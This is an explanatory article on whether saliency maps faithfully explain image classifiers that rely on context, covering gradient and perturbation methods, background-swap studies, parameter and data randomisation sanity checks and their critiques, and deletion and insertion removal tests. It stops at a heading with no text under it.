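# Testing whether saliency maps are faithful and useful when vision models rely on context

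## What are saliency maps, and how do vision models depend on context?

A saliency map is an array of numbers that scores how important each pixel or region of an image is to a vision model's output. Software usually draws it as a heat map over the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) wrote that people hope to use such maps to debug a model, reveal bias it has learned, and perhaps satisfy a regulator. Each of these uses assumes that the map shows what drove the output. That is hard to check because there is no separate record of what a neural network used, and it is harder still when the model depends on an object's surroundings as well as the object itself.

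Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image $x$, a list of $d$ pixel values, and returns a class score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A saliency method is a function $E$ that takes the same image and returns a saliency map, an array of importance scores called attributions. In the simplest case, the map has one attribution for each of the $d$ pixel values. For most methods, a map is specific to one image, one model and one class, so the maps for "dog" and "cat" can differ on the same photograph.

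### How the maps are computed

The oldest family uses the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed very slightly:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Gradients have a known weakness, saturation. Once the score has levelled off, a small change to a decisive pixel does almost nothing, and the pixel looks unimportant. Gradient times input, $x \odot \partial S_c(x)/\partial x$, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value to soften this. Integrated Gradients goes further. It starts from a baseline image $\bar{x}$ that stands for "nothing there", often plain black, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

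$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions then add up to the difference between the two images' scores. The choice of baseline matters because a black baseline always gives black pixels zero attribution, however the model uses them.

SmoothGrad reduces the speckle in such maps by averaging the maps for $N$ copies of the image, each with random noise $g_i$ added, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i E(x + g_i)$. Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient calculation by setting every negative entry to zero as the gradient travels back through the network's rectifiers (units that pass positive values and block negative ones).

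Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where each feature map $A^k$ is a coarse grid showing where some learned pattern occurs. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $w_k$, then computes $\max(0, \sum_k w_k A^k)$ and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The output is a blurry region rather than a pixel-level outline.

Perturbation methods need no gradients. They change part of the image and record what happens to the score. Occlusion slides a blank patch across the picture. RISE hides many random sets of regions and averages the masks, weighted by the score that survived. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides segments of the image and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. A fourth variant searches for the smallest mask $M$ that preserves the prediction. Hoyer, Munoz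 and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, built on this version, which for a classifier amounts to

$$M^* = \arg\min_M \; \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 + \max\big(S_c(x) - S_c(p(x, M)),\, 0\big)$$

Here $p(x, M)$ keeps the pixels inside the mask and replaces the others with a flat colour, a blur or noise, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a larger mask. How the image is altered affects the result. *DECAF* (You, 2026) kept the models and the final images fixed and changed only how the images emerged from a blur, by gradual blending or patch by patch. The models' total response was nearly 80% larger when the images emerged patch by patch.

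Shapley-based methods, of which SHAP is the best known, borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are $n$ image regions, and $v(T)$ is the class score when only the regions in the set $T$ are visible. Region $i$ receives its average contribution over all the orders in which the regions could appear:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

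The number of sets doubles with every added region, so practical versions approximate the sum.

Attention rollout applies to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and update each patch's representation using information from the others, weighted by attention. Rollout averages the attention weights within each layer into a matrix $A_l$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to account for information that skips the layer, and multiplies the resulting matrices together to get $R = \tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_1$, where $\tilde{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)$. The row of $R$ for the token that feeds the classifier gives one score per patch. The calculation doesn't use the class score, so rollout produces the same map for every class.

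### Four ways to depend on context

The object is the thing the label names, and the context is everything else in the image, including other objects, the background and the lighting. A model has a contextual dependency when changing only the context changes its output for the object. Models can depend on context in several ways, and a correct saliency map would look different for each.

In the simplest case, a model relies on a spurious correlation instead of the object. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used 20 photographs to train a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

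In a joint dependency, the correct label depends on both the object and its context. For example, a person astride a motorbike is a "rider" but would be a pedestrian without it. Hoyer and colleagues studied a network that labels every pixel of a street scene and found that the motorbike was salient for the correct label "rider". In another image, the network labelled a cyclist's legs correctly but mislabelled the upper body as "person", and the bicycle was salient only for the legs. Relying on context is not a fault here, because the context is part of what "rider" means.

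In a substitute dependency, either the object or its context is enough for the model to make its prediction. For example, a model might output "racket" for a photograph of a tennis racket on a tennis court if it is given either the racket or the court. Blanking out only one of them doesn't change the prediction. This fits the definition of a contextual dependency awkwardly, because changing the context alone may have no effect. The dependence appears only when the object is hidden or unclear.

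The suppressor is the least intuitive kind of context. Suppose a model uses redness to sort tomatoes into ripe and unripe, in photographs taken under different lamps. A warm lamp makes every tomato look redder. The white wall behind the fruit has no statistical relation to ripeness, but its tint depends on the lamp's colour, so a model that subtracts the wall's redness from the tomato's will make fewer mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether a correct saliency map should highlight the wall.

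### How much accuracy depends on the background

The standard evidence that ordinary classifiers behave in these ways comes from ImageNet-9, a dataset that Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Noise or Signal*. They took images from ImageNet, the photograph collection on which most classifiers train, and grouped them into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images each. They used an algorithm called GrabCut to trace each object's outline, and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. They then pasted the objects onto new backgrounds to make several variants of the dataset. Mixed-Same uses a background from another image of the object's own class, and Mixed-Rand uses one from a random class. Mixed-Next uses one from the next class in a fixed order, so all objects of a given class get backgrounds from the same wrong class. Only-FG puts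 the object on a black background, and other variants remove the object and keep the background.

Mixed-Same is the important control because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, which lower accuracy on their own. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured reliance on the background as the gap in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which have the same artefacts. The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for models trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for models trained only on images of the nine classes. Classifiers trained on backgrounds alone reached roughly 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of that accuracy came from the size of the hole where the object had been. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier output the background's class.

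Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, ran the test again on 3,602 of the images, those in which context fills more than 30% of the picture. Their accuracies, in percent, for three of the models were:

| Test images | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50, trained on the nine classes | ViT-Base (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.5 |
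| Only-FG | 88.1 | 84.5 | 84.9 |
| Mixed-Same | 89.6 | 90.7 | 89.3 |
| Mixed-Rand | 83.8 | 76.2 | 83.7 |
| Mixed-Next | 82.1 | 72.2 | 82.5 |

The standard ResNet-50's fall from 95.9% to 82.1% overstates the effect of the wrong background. Of those 13.8 points, 6.3 are lost just by moving the object onto another background from its own class. The other 7.5 are lost when that background is replaced with one from a different class. For the ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes, this second drop is 18.5 points.

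Xiao and colleagues also sorted individual images by comparing a model's predictions on the full image, on Mixed-Rand and on the background alone. About 35% of images needed their background, meaning that the model was right on the full image but wrong once the background was random. The model also got some of these right from the background alone, as it would if it used the background in place of the object. It got others right only from the full image, which is consistent with a joint dependency, but a suppressor or a random background that actively misled the model would produce the same result. Images that the model got right in all three conditions were labeled "BG Irrelevant", although they include every substitute dependency, where either the object or the background is enough. Swapping backgrounds can therefore show that context matters to a model, but not which of the four arrangements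 is present.

Newer models are less sensitive to background, but the improvement is uneven. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, computed the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand accuracy for 326 models. It was 7 points for ResNet-50, 6 for CLIP-L/14 (a model trained on images with captions) and 3 for EVA02-B/14, the model with the best overall score in their study. But the gap averaged 12 points for 13 models that learned their features without labels and had only a final classification layer added. Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, found a similar gap for three encoders trained on about 92 million captioned images, again with only a final layer added. The encoders scored 96 to 97% on the original images, 89 to 91% on Mixed-Same and 77 to 80% on Mixed-Rand. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that their encoder was the least sensitive to background because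 its accuracy fell the least from the originals, but its gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand was about the same as a rival's (11.3 points against 11.1).

In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (November 2026), Li cut eight kinds of animal and vehicle out of photographs and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. Li used half of a pool of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the pairing of objects and backgrounds that reduced accuracy most, then tested the other half on new photographs. Those classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. Classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy tended to lose most, and those trained on more than the standard ImageNet data lost less.

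In Li's results, the effect of background varied widely by class. Accuracy on airplane cut-outs was 51 points lower against buildings than against plain grey, 44 points lower against grass and 4 points lower against clouds, while no background changed accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. How rarely an object and a background appear together does not fully explain these drops, since buildings appear in 37% of the airplane photographs in Li's source collection. A model can depend heavily on context for one class and hardly at all for another, so a single figure for the whole model is a poor guide to any one prediction.

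Context can help or hurt models that take an image and a question and reply in text. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), masking the background raised object recognition accuracy from 62% to 71% for LLaVA but lowered it from 91% to 76% for InternVL. In a small test in *ORIC* (2025), several such models had to say whether a named object was in a photograph. They did well on 50 questions in which the scene hinted at the right answer, because the objects that were present tended to suit the scene and the absent ones tended not to. The researchers then kept the photographs and the right answers but asked about different objects, so that the present ones suited the scene less well and the absent ones suited it better. Scores dropped to around 60 on a scale where random guessing gives about 50.

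### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

Suppose the wolf classifier is given an image of a husky in snow, and a saliency map highlights the snow. Asking whether the map is good involves three separate questions.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what influences the model's output, and plausibility is the degree to which it matches what a person expects the model to use. We can say with some confidence that the snow map is faithful, because the experimenters set up the classifier to use snow and then saw that its predictions depended on snow. The map is implausible because people expect the model to use the animal. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language models and warned against conflating the two properties. A map of the husky's face would have been plausible but unfaithful, which they consider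 possibly the worst combination because it can lead people to trust the model without good reason.

Utility is how much a map improves a person's measured performance on a task. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed ten of a classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier got two of them wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any maps, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no comparison group, so part of the change may have come from looking at the same pictures twice. Even so, the map seems to have been useful despite being implausible.

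A saliency map's usefulness always depends on the task. The snow map helps someone decide whether to deploy the classifier, but not find the dog in the picture. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several purposes that explanations serve among people, including learning, checking another person's understanding, assigning blame and persuading. Of these, plausibility directly serves only persuasion, and a map can persuade without being right. A likely example is transformers trained without labels, which are known for attention maps that trace objects closely. Hesse and colleagues found that, with only a final layer added, models trained this way relied on backgrounds more than their conventionally trained counterparts did.

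## What do sanity checks show about a saliency method?

A saliency map can trace an animal neatly for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, also draws a neat outline without a model or training data. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues compared edge maps with saliency maps of the same photographs and found some of them strikingly similar. They proposed two tests to catch saliency methods that behave like edge detectors. In both, the experimenter swaps the trained model for one that has learned nothing useful and checks whether the map changes, because a map that would look the same whatever the model had learned can't explain what it learned.

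### Two ways to break a model

In the parameter randomisation test, the experimenter computes a map for a trained network, replaces some of the network's weights with random numbers, and computes the map again for the same image. The cascading version starts at the top layer, which outputs the class scores, and works down until all the weights are random. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, to isolate each layer's effect. Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade in 17 steps on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They also tested small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes).

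The data randomisation test shuffles the training labels instead, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7. The experimenter trains a fresh network on these labels until it predicts the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. The network can only do so by memorising the images, and it does no better than chance on new ones. The experimenter then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the true diagnoses, those maps would explain nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

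Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are, and Adebayo and colleagues used four. Spearman correlation ranks the pixels of each map by attribution and compares the rankings, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. They computed it once on the attributions as they stood and once on absolute values, which treat a pixel that counts strongly against the class like one that counts strongly for it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps. For windows $A$ and $B$ with means $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$, it is

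$$\text{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{c_1 + 2\bar{A}\bar{B}}{c_1 + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{B}^2} \cdot \frac{c_2 + 2\,\text{cov}(A,B)}{c_2 + \text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The fourth measure divides each map into cells, counts the directions of the edges in each cell (a histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG), and correlates the counts. As a calibration, the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. They did not fix a score that separates a pass from a fail.

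### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, failed because their maps hardly changed, whichever layers' weights were randomized. For a network that estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, the Guided Backpropagation maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. When networks were trained on random labels, the maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation's maps also changed, but they still marked most of the digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for real explanations.

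Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to show how a map can pick out edges without any learning. It slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is then

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of the image every position has the same $a$, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge the pattern of ones and zeros differs, and a line appears in the map. This happens for random filters as well as learned ones.

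The verdicts did not always match the SSIM scores. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation both had scores among the highest, yet Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, which may keep SSIM high even when the highlighted region moves.

### Why Integrated Gradients looks unchanged

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. After the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, both maps still showed the outline of a bird. SSIM, HOG correlation and the Spearman correlation of absolute values also stayed high. But the Spearman correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

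This happens because both methods multiply by the input. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives pixel $i$ the attribution $x_i u_i$, where $u_i$ is the averaged gradient. After randomisation, the averaged gradient is $v_i$ and the attribution is $x_i v_i$. If the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ are unrelated, the signed maps are uncorrelated. But the magnitudes $|x_i||u_i|$ and $|x_i||v_i|$ still share the factor $|x_i|$, so heat maps that show only magnitudes partly reproduce the input both before and after randomisation. Bright pixels tend to score high, and black pixels score zero.

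Researchers already disagreed about whether this counts against the method. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and three co-authors, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random networks produce much the same explanations as trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied that nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and that so many shared zeros push the correlation of absolute values close to 1 regardless of the weights. On the remaining pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random, which is about as low as it can go, because multiplying one image by two unrelated random vectors gives 0.42. With signs kept, the correlation fell to zero.

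Sundararajan and Taly also noted that the sum of the attributions approached zero as the network lost its trained weights. A heat map scaled to its own maximum hides this change. They covered only Integrated Gradients on MNIST, and said they had not shown the method to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown it to be untrustworthy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* came later and reports correlations computed both with and without the attributions' signs, so the two sides largely agree on the numbers. They still disagree about whether to judge a method by its array of attributions or by the picture made from them, though Sundararajan and Taly conceded that people look at the picture.

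Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from multiplying by the input. They computed Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without this step. When they left it out, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps was almost half as large, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on. They recommend comparing the two versions. Without the multiplication, however, the attributions no longer add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline.

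### The choice of images affects the verdict

MNIST and ImageNet photographs mostly show one object in the middle of the frame. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that this confounds the test comparing saliency maps from trained and random networks. A random network still responds to the digit in an MNIST image, because there is nothing else to respond to, and the trained network uses the digit too. A good saliency method could therefore give similar maps for both networks, so the similarity doesn't show that the method is flawed.

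They put the argument in causal terms. The task, meaning the joint distribution of images and labels, determines both what the trained model learns and which images the experimenter tests it on. To isolate the effect of the model on the map, one has to compare maps within each task and average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for model $M$, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random model. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect summed over only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which a trained network should use a part of the image that a random network does not.

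In the simplest task, the researchers removed the bottom half of 50% of the MNIST images and trained a network to identify which ones were cut. On a complete digit, Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. Next, the researchers added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition, each to 99% accuracy. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

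The last task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and its class was always the label. The other came from a group that included baboon and payphone. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. For a pair showing an espresso and a baboon, both methods highlighted only the espresso when applied to the fine-tuned network, but they highlighted both photographs when applied to a random network or to one trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs.

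Guided Backpropagation therefore does respond to what a model has learned, at least when the images contain something for the model to ignore. The evidence is limited to two methods and to example maps judged by eye, a kind of judgement Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. It also does not overturn the original finding about ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate one method from another, not that Guided Backpropagation is a good method.

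### What random top layers leave in place

A second criticism concerns the cascade itself. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a conflict between two tests. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer, do badly under randomisation. But when the researchers blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the drop in the model's output, both methods clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Several of the researchers, including Binder, had helped to develop LRP. They also acknowledged that blurred images are themselves implausible inputs, so the conflict alone does not show which test is at fault.

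Their first explanation is that the similarity measures give noisy maps good scores. If one map is noise unrelated to the other, the covariance in the SSIM formula is zero, and the second fraction becomes $c_2/(c_2 + \text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B))$, which is close to zero, so a map of pure noise gets an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep rectifier networks behave much like noise, so gradient maps may do well partly because they are noisy.

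Their second explanation is that a partly randomised network still does much of what it did before. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the untouched lower part and $g$ is the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals around the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores before and after were strongly correlated, so a faithful map should hardly change.

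They also showed that strong signals tend to stay strong. Suppose two groups of units feed into the same unit above, and every output in the first group is at least $K$ times as large as any in the second. Under random weights, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is the probability that a Cauchy variable exceeds $K$, where the scale of the distribution depends on the relative sizes of the groups. For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, the chance is about 3%. So the regions that most strongly activate the lower layers will usually dominate the map, regardless of the layers above.

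Binder and colleagues agreed that changing the model should change the explanation, but they objected to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They would use the check only to see whether randomisation changes a map at all.

### Revised tests and current practice

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One revision averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that noise in the maps improves a method's score less, and randomises the network's layers from the bottom up. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps then looked much less sensitive to randomisation, while Guided Backpropagation's score barely moved. The largest gap between methods narrowed only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The researchers conceded that noisiness may be a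 real property of a method, so smoothing it away before the test could bias the results.

The other revision drops similarity measures and asks whether the map becomes more disorderly once the whole network is random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ and $\hat{e}$ are the maps before and after, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the attributions. By this measure Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, reversing the 2018 order. No method was best in every setting, and in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP ranked slightly below purely random attributions. But every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no version of the test that Binder and colleagues recommend.

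Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1, by whether results stayed stable under tiny disturbances and changed under large ones. One of the two revisions scored highest in each of 16 settings, often by less than the margin of error. The revisions scored between 0.53 and 0.74, compared with 0.52 to 0.69 for the original. The entropy version is particularly weak for studying context because a histogram counts how many pixels have each value but doesn't record where they are, so a map of the animal and a map of the background could get the same score.

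In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji doubted that anyone can predict how an explanation should respond to random weights, so they instead compared each network's maps at several points during training with those of the finished network. For Grad-CAM and LIME, the maps became more like the final ones as accuracy rose.

Researchers still run the original test in 2026, with varying results. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, randomising only the final classifier cut the rank correlation of Grad-CAM maps to 0.39. For SmoothGrad maps, the correlation was 0.75 after the same step and 0.81 after the next block down was also randomised. It fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when the randomisation went deeper. The researchers judged that SmoothGrad partly failed, although its maps had changed substantially in the 2018 data test.

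The result of a sanity check can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a vision transformer that produces its own importance map. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the overlap between their top 10% of patches was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values always have a high cosine similarity because they share a large constant component. Some researchers have adjusted their tests in response to the criticisms. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises the entire network and leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the same criticisms and keeps the test as a complementary diagnostic, but randomises only the last three layers of its network.

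### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, so a saliency map can explain either the name or one of the box's coordinates. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the parameter test on three detectors, using Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. Using 15 images of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, they scored each combination by eye on six criteria, such as whether the randomised detector's map looked like an edge map or showed artefacts. Higher scores meant greater sensitivity to the weights.

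The detector mattered more than the saliency method. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with all four methods and SSD scored 5 with all four. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with Integrated Gradients but 1 with Guided Backpropagation, whose maps turned into a checkerboard pattern that kept SSIM high. Guided Backpropagation probably did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no rectifiers, so the method has nothing to modify and reduces to the plain gradient. An overall verdict on Guided Backpropagation therefore combines results from different calculations on different networks.

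For the data test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a version of SSD to find debris in sonar images, using random labels and boxes with added noise. Every method they tried passed, although for some detections the maps differed only in intensity and texture. The standard for passing was also loose in the parameter test. The researchers wrote that every method passed because every map had changed, but they also described Faster R-CNN as failing.

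Two of the six criteria concern context. A random detector's map gained a point for highlighting more than one object and lost a point for highlighting only the object in the box. The reasoning was that a sound detector's map should stay on the object unless context fools the detector. But if a detector rightly uses a motorbike to recognise its rider, the trained map should already cover both, so a map that covers both after randomisation is not evidence of sensitivity.

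### Telling two working models apart

Suppose two classifiers both label a photograph "wolf", one because it recognises the animal and the other because it recognises the snow around it. To tell them apart, a saliency method must highlight the animal for the first and the snow for the second. If $E(x; f)$ is the method's map for image $x$ and model $f$, this requires $E(x; f_{\text{animal}}) \neq E(x; f_{\text{snow}})$. A sanity check compares a working model with a randomised one, so passing it establishes only that $E(x; f_{\text{animal}}) \neq E(x; f_{\text{random}})$.

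A saliency method must still be sensitive to the weights here. If its map never depends on the weights, it gives both classifiers the same map and can't help anyone choose between them. It also can't help anyone debug a model or look for bias. Some uses of a heat map don't require this sensitivity. For example, an edge detector might be enough for cropping a photograph around its main subject, which requires no knowledge of any classifier. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs also showed that one failed check doesn't prove a method ignores the weights everywhere.

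Passing is not enough for any of these purposes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative. To take an invented example, a method could trace the animal's outline whenever a network is accurate on new images, and otherwise print noise. It would pass both tests, because networks with random weights or trained on shuffled labels do no better than chance on new images, but it would give the wolf classifier and the snow classifier identical outlines. Another method could use the weights only to seed a random number generator. Its maps would differ for every pair of models, so it would do very well when judged by SSIM, but nobody could tell from the maps which classifier uses the snow.

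Real methods are not this contrived, but they could plausibly have a milder version of the first problem. Developers often build classifiers by adding a new top layer to a network that someone else has trained. Two such classifiers can share every lower layer, including units that respond to fur and units that respond to snow, and differ only in how the top layer weighs those units. If strong signals in the lower layers dominate the maps, as Binder and colleagues found after top-down randomisation, the two classifiers' maps may look similar even though the classifiers rely on different features.

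A model's reliance on context can also change the result of the check. In a photograph of a wolf on smooth snow, most of the edges belong to the wolf, so a random network's map will tend to highlight the animal. A faithful map of a classifier that recognises the wolf will also highlight the animal, so the two maps will look similar. A faithful map of a classifier that relies on the snow will highlight the snow, so it will differ more from the random network's map. The same saliency method can therefore seem more sensitive on the model that relies on the background, for reasons unrelated to the method's quality.

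Replacing random models with real ones in a sanity check helps only if some of the models compared make the same predictions. Daroya and colleagues counted a change in the map as desirable only where the prediction had also changed, which excludes two classifiers that both predict "wolf" for different reasons. Yona and Greenfeld came closer to the needed comparison with two networks, one for digits and one for shapes, that both performed well and were given the same images. But the digit and the shape were separate items, and each network needed only one of them for its task, whereas an ordinary classifier may use an object and its background together. When researchers have trained models to depend on context, saliency methods that pass the sanity checks have sometimes failed to reveal that dependence.

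## How do removal tests measure faithfulness?

Removal tests change the image and keep the model fixed, whereas sanity checks change the model. The experimenter hides parts of the image in the order of their attributions and records how the class score changes. If a classifier labels an image "wolf" because of the snow, hiding the snow should lower the "wolf" score faster than hiding anything else. The experimenter doesn't have to decide in advance which parts of the image the model should use, so a map that highlights the background can still do well. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave this as a reason for using removal tests in *RISE*. They pointed out that comparing a map with a box drawn around a car counts highlighting the road as a mistake, even if the classifier used the road to label the image "car".

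### The procedure

Most removal tests follow the same steps:

1. Compute the saliency map for one image and one class, usually the class that the model predicted.
2. Divide the image into pixels or small patches and sort them by attribution, highest first.
3. Record the class score for the intact image.
4. Replace the highest-ranked regions with a filler, such as plain grey, and record the score again.
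5. Repeat until nothing of the image is left, then compute the area under the curve of scores.

If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after step $k$ of $K$, and $S_c$ is the model's probability for the class, the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{S_c(x^{(k-1)}) + S_c(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

In an invented example, removing the image in four steps, in the order given by one map, lowers the probability of "wolf" from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The area under the probability curve is 0.23. If another map's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.05, the area is 0.57, so the first map scores better. Both curves start with the full image and end with an empty one, so the areas differ only because of the order of removal.

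Petsiuk and colleagues called this area the deletion score. Their insertion score instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a larger area is better. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, their own method, RISE, scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. But RISE works by hiding regions, much as the deletion test does.

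An older version of the test is called pixel flipping, because it began with black-and-white images in which the experimenter flipped each pixel to the other colour. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They replaced patches of 9×9 pixels with random colours until they had changed 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image, and measured the area over the curve:

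$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} S_c(x^{(0)}) - S_c(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $L$ is the number of patches changed, and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. A higher value is better. LRP scored higher than gradient maps and deconvolution, an older method, on all three photograph collections tested. All five researchers who ran the test had helped to develop LRP.

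The saliency methods beat a random removal order by a much smaller margin on two scene datasets than on ImageNet. Samek and colleagues attribute this to cluttered scenes having evidence almost everywhere, whereas the background matters less for recognising objects. So when a model draws on the whole scene, any saliency method has less room to outperform a random order.

The area under the curve also hides the curve's shape. In a comparison from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the score fell fastest at first with Integrated Gradients but then levelled off. Deletion and insertion can also favour different maps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion because they restore useful secondary information sooner. The paper gives this as the reason RISE does so well on insertion.

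### What goes in the gap

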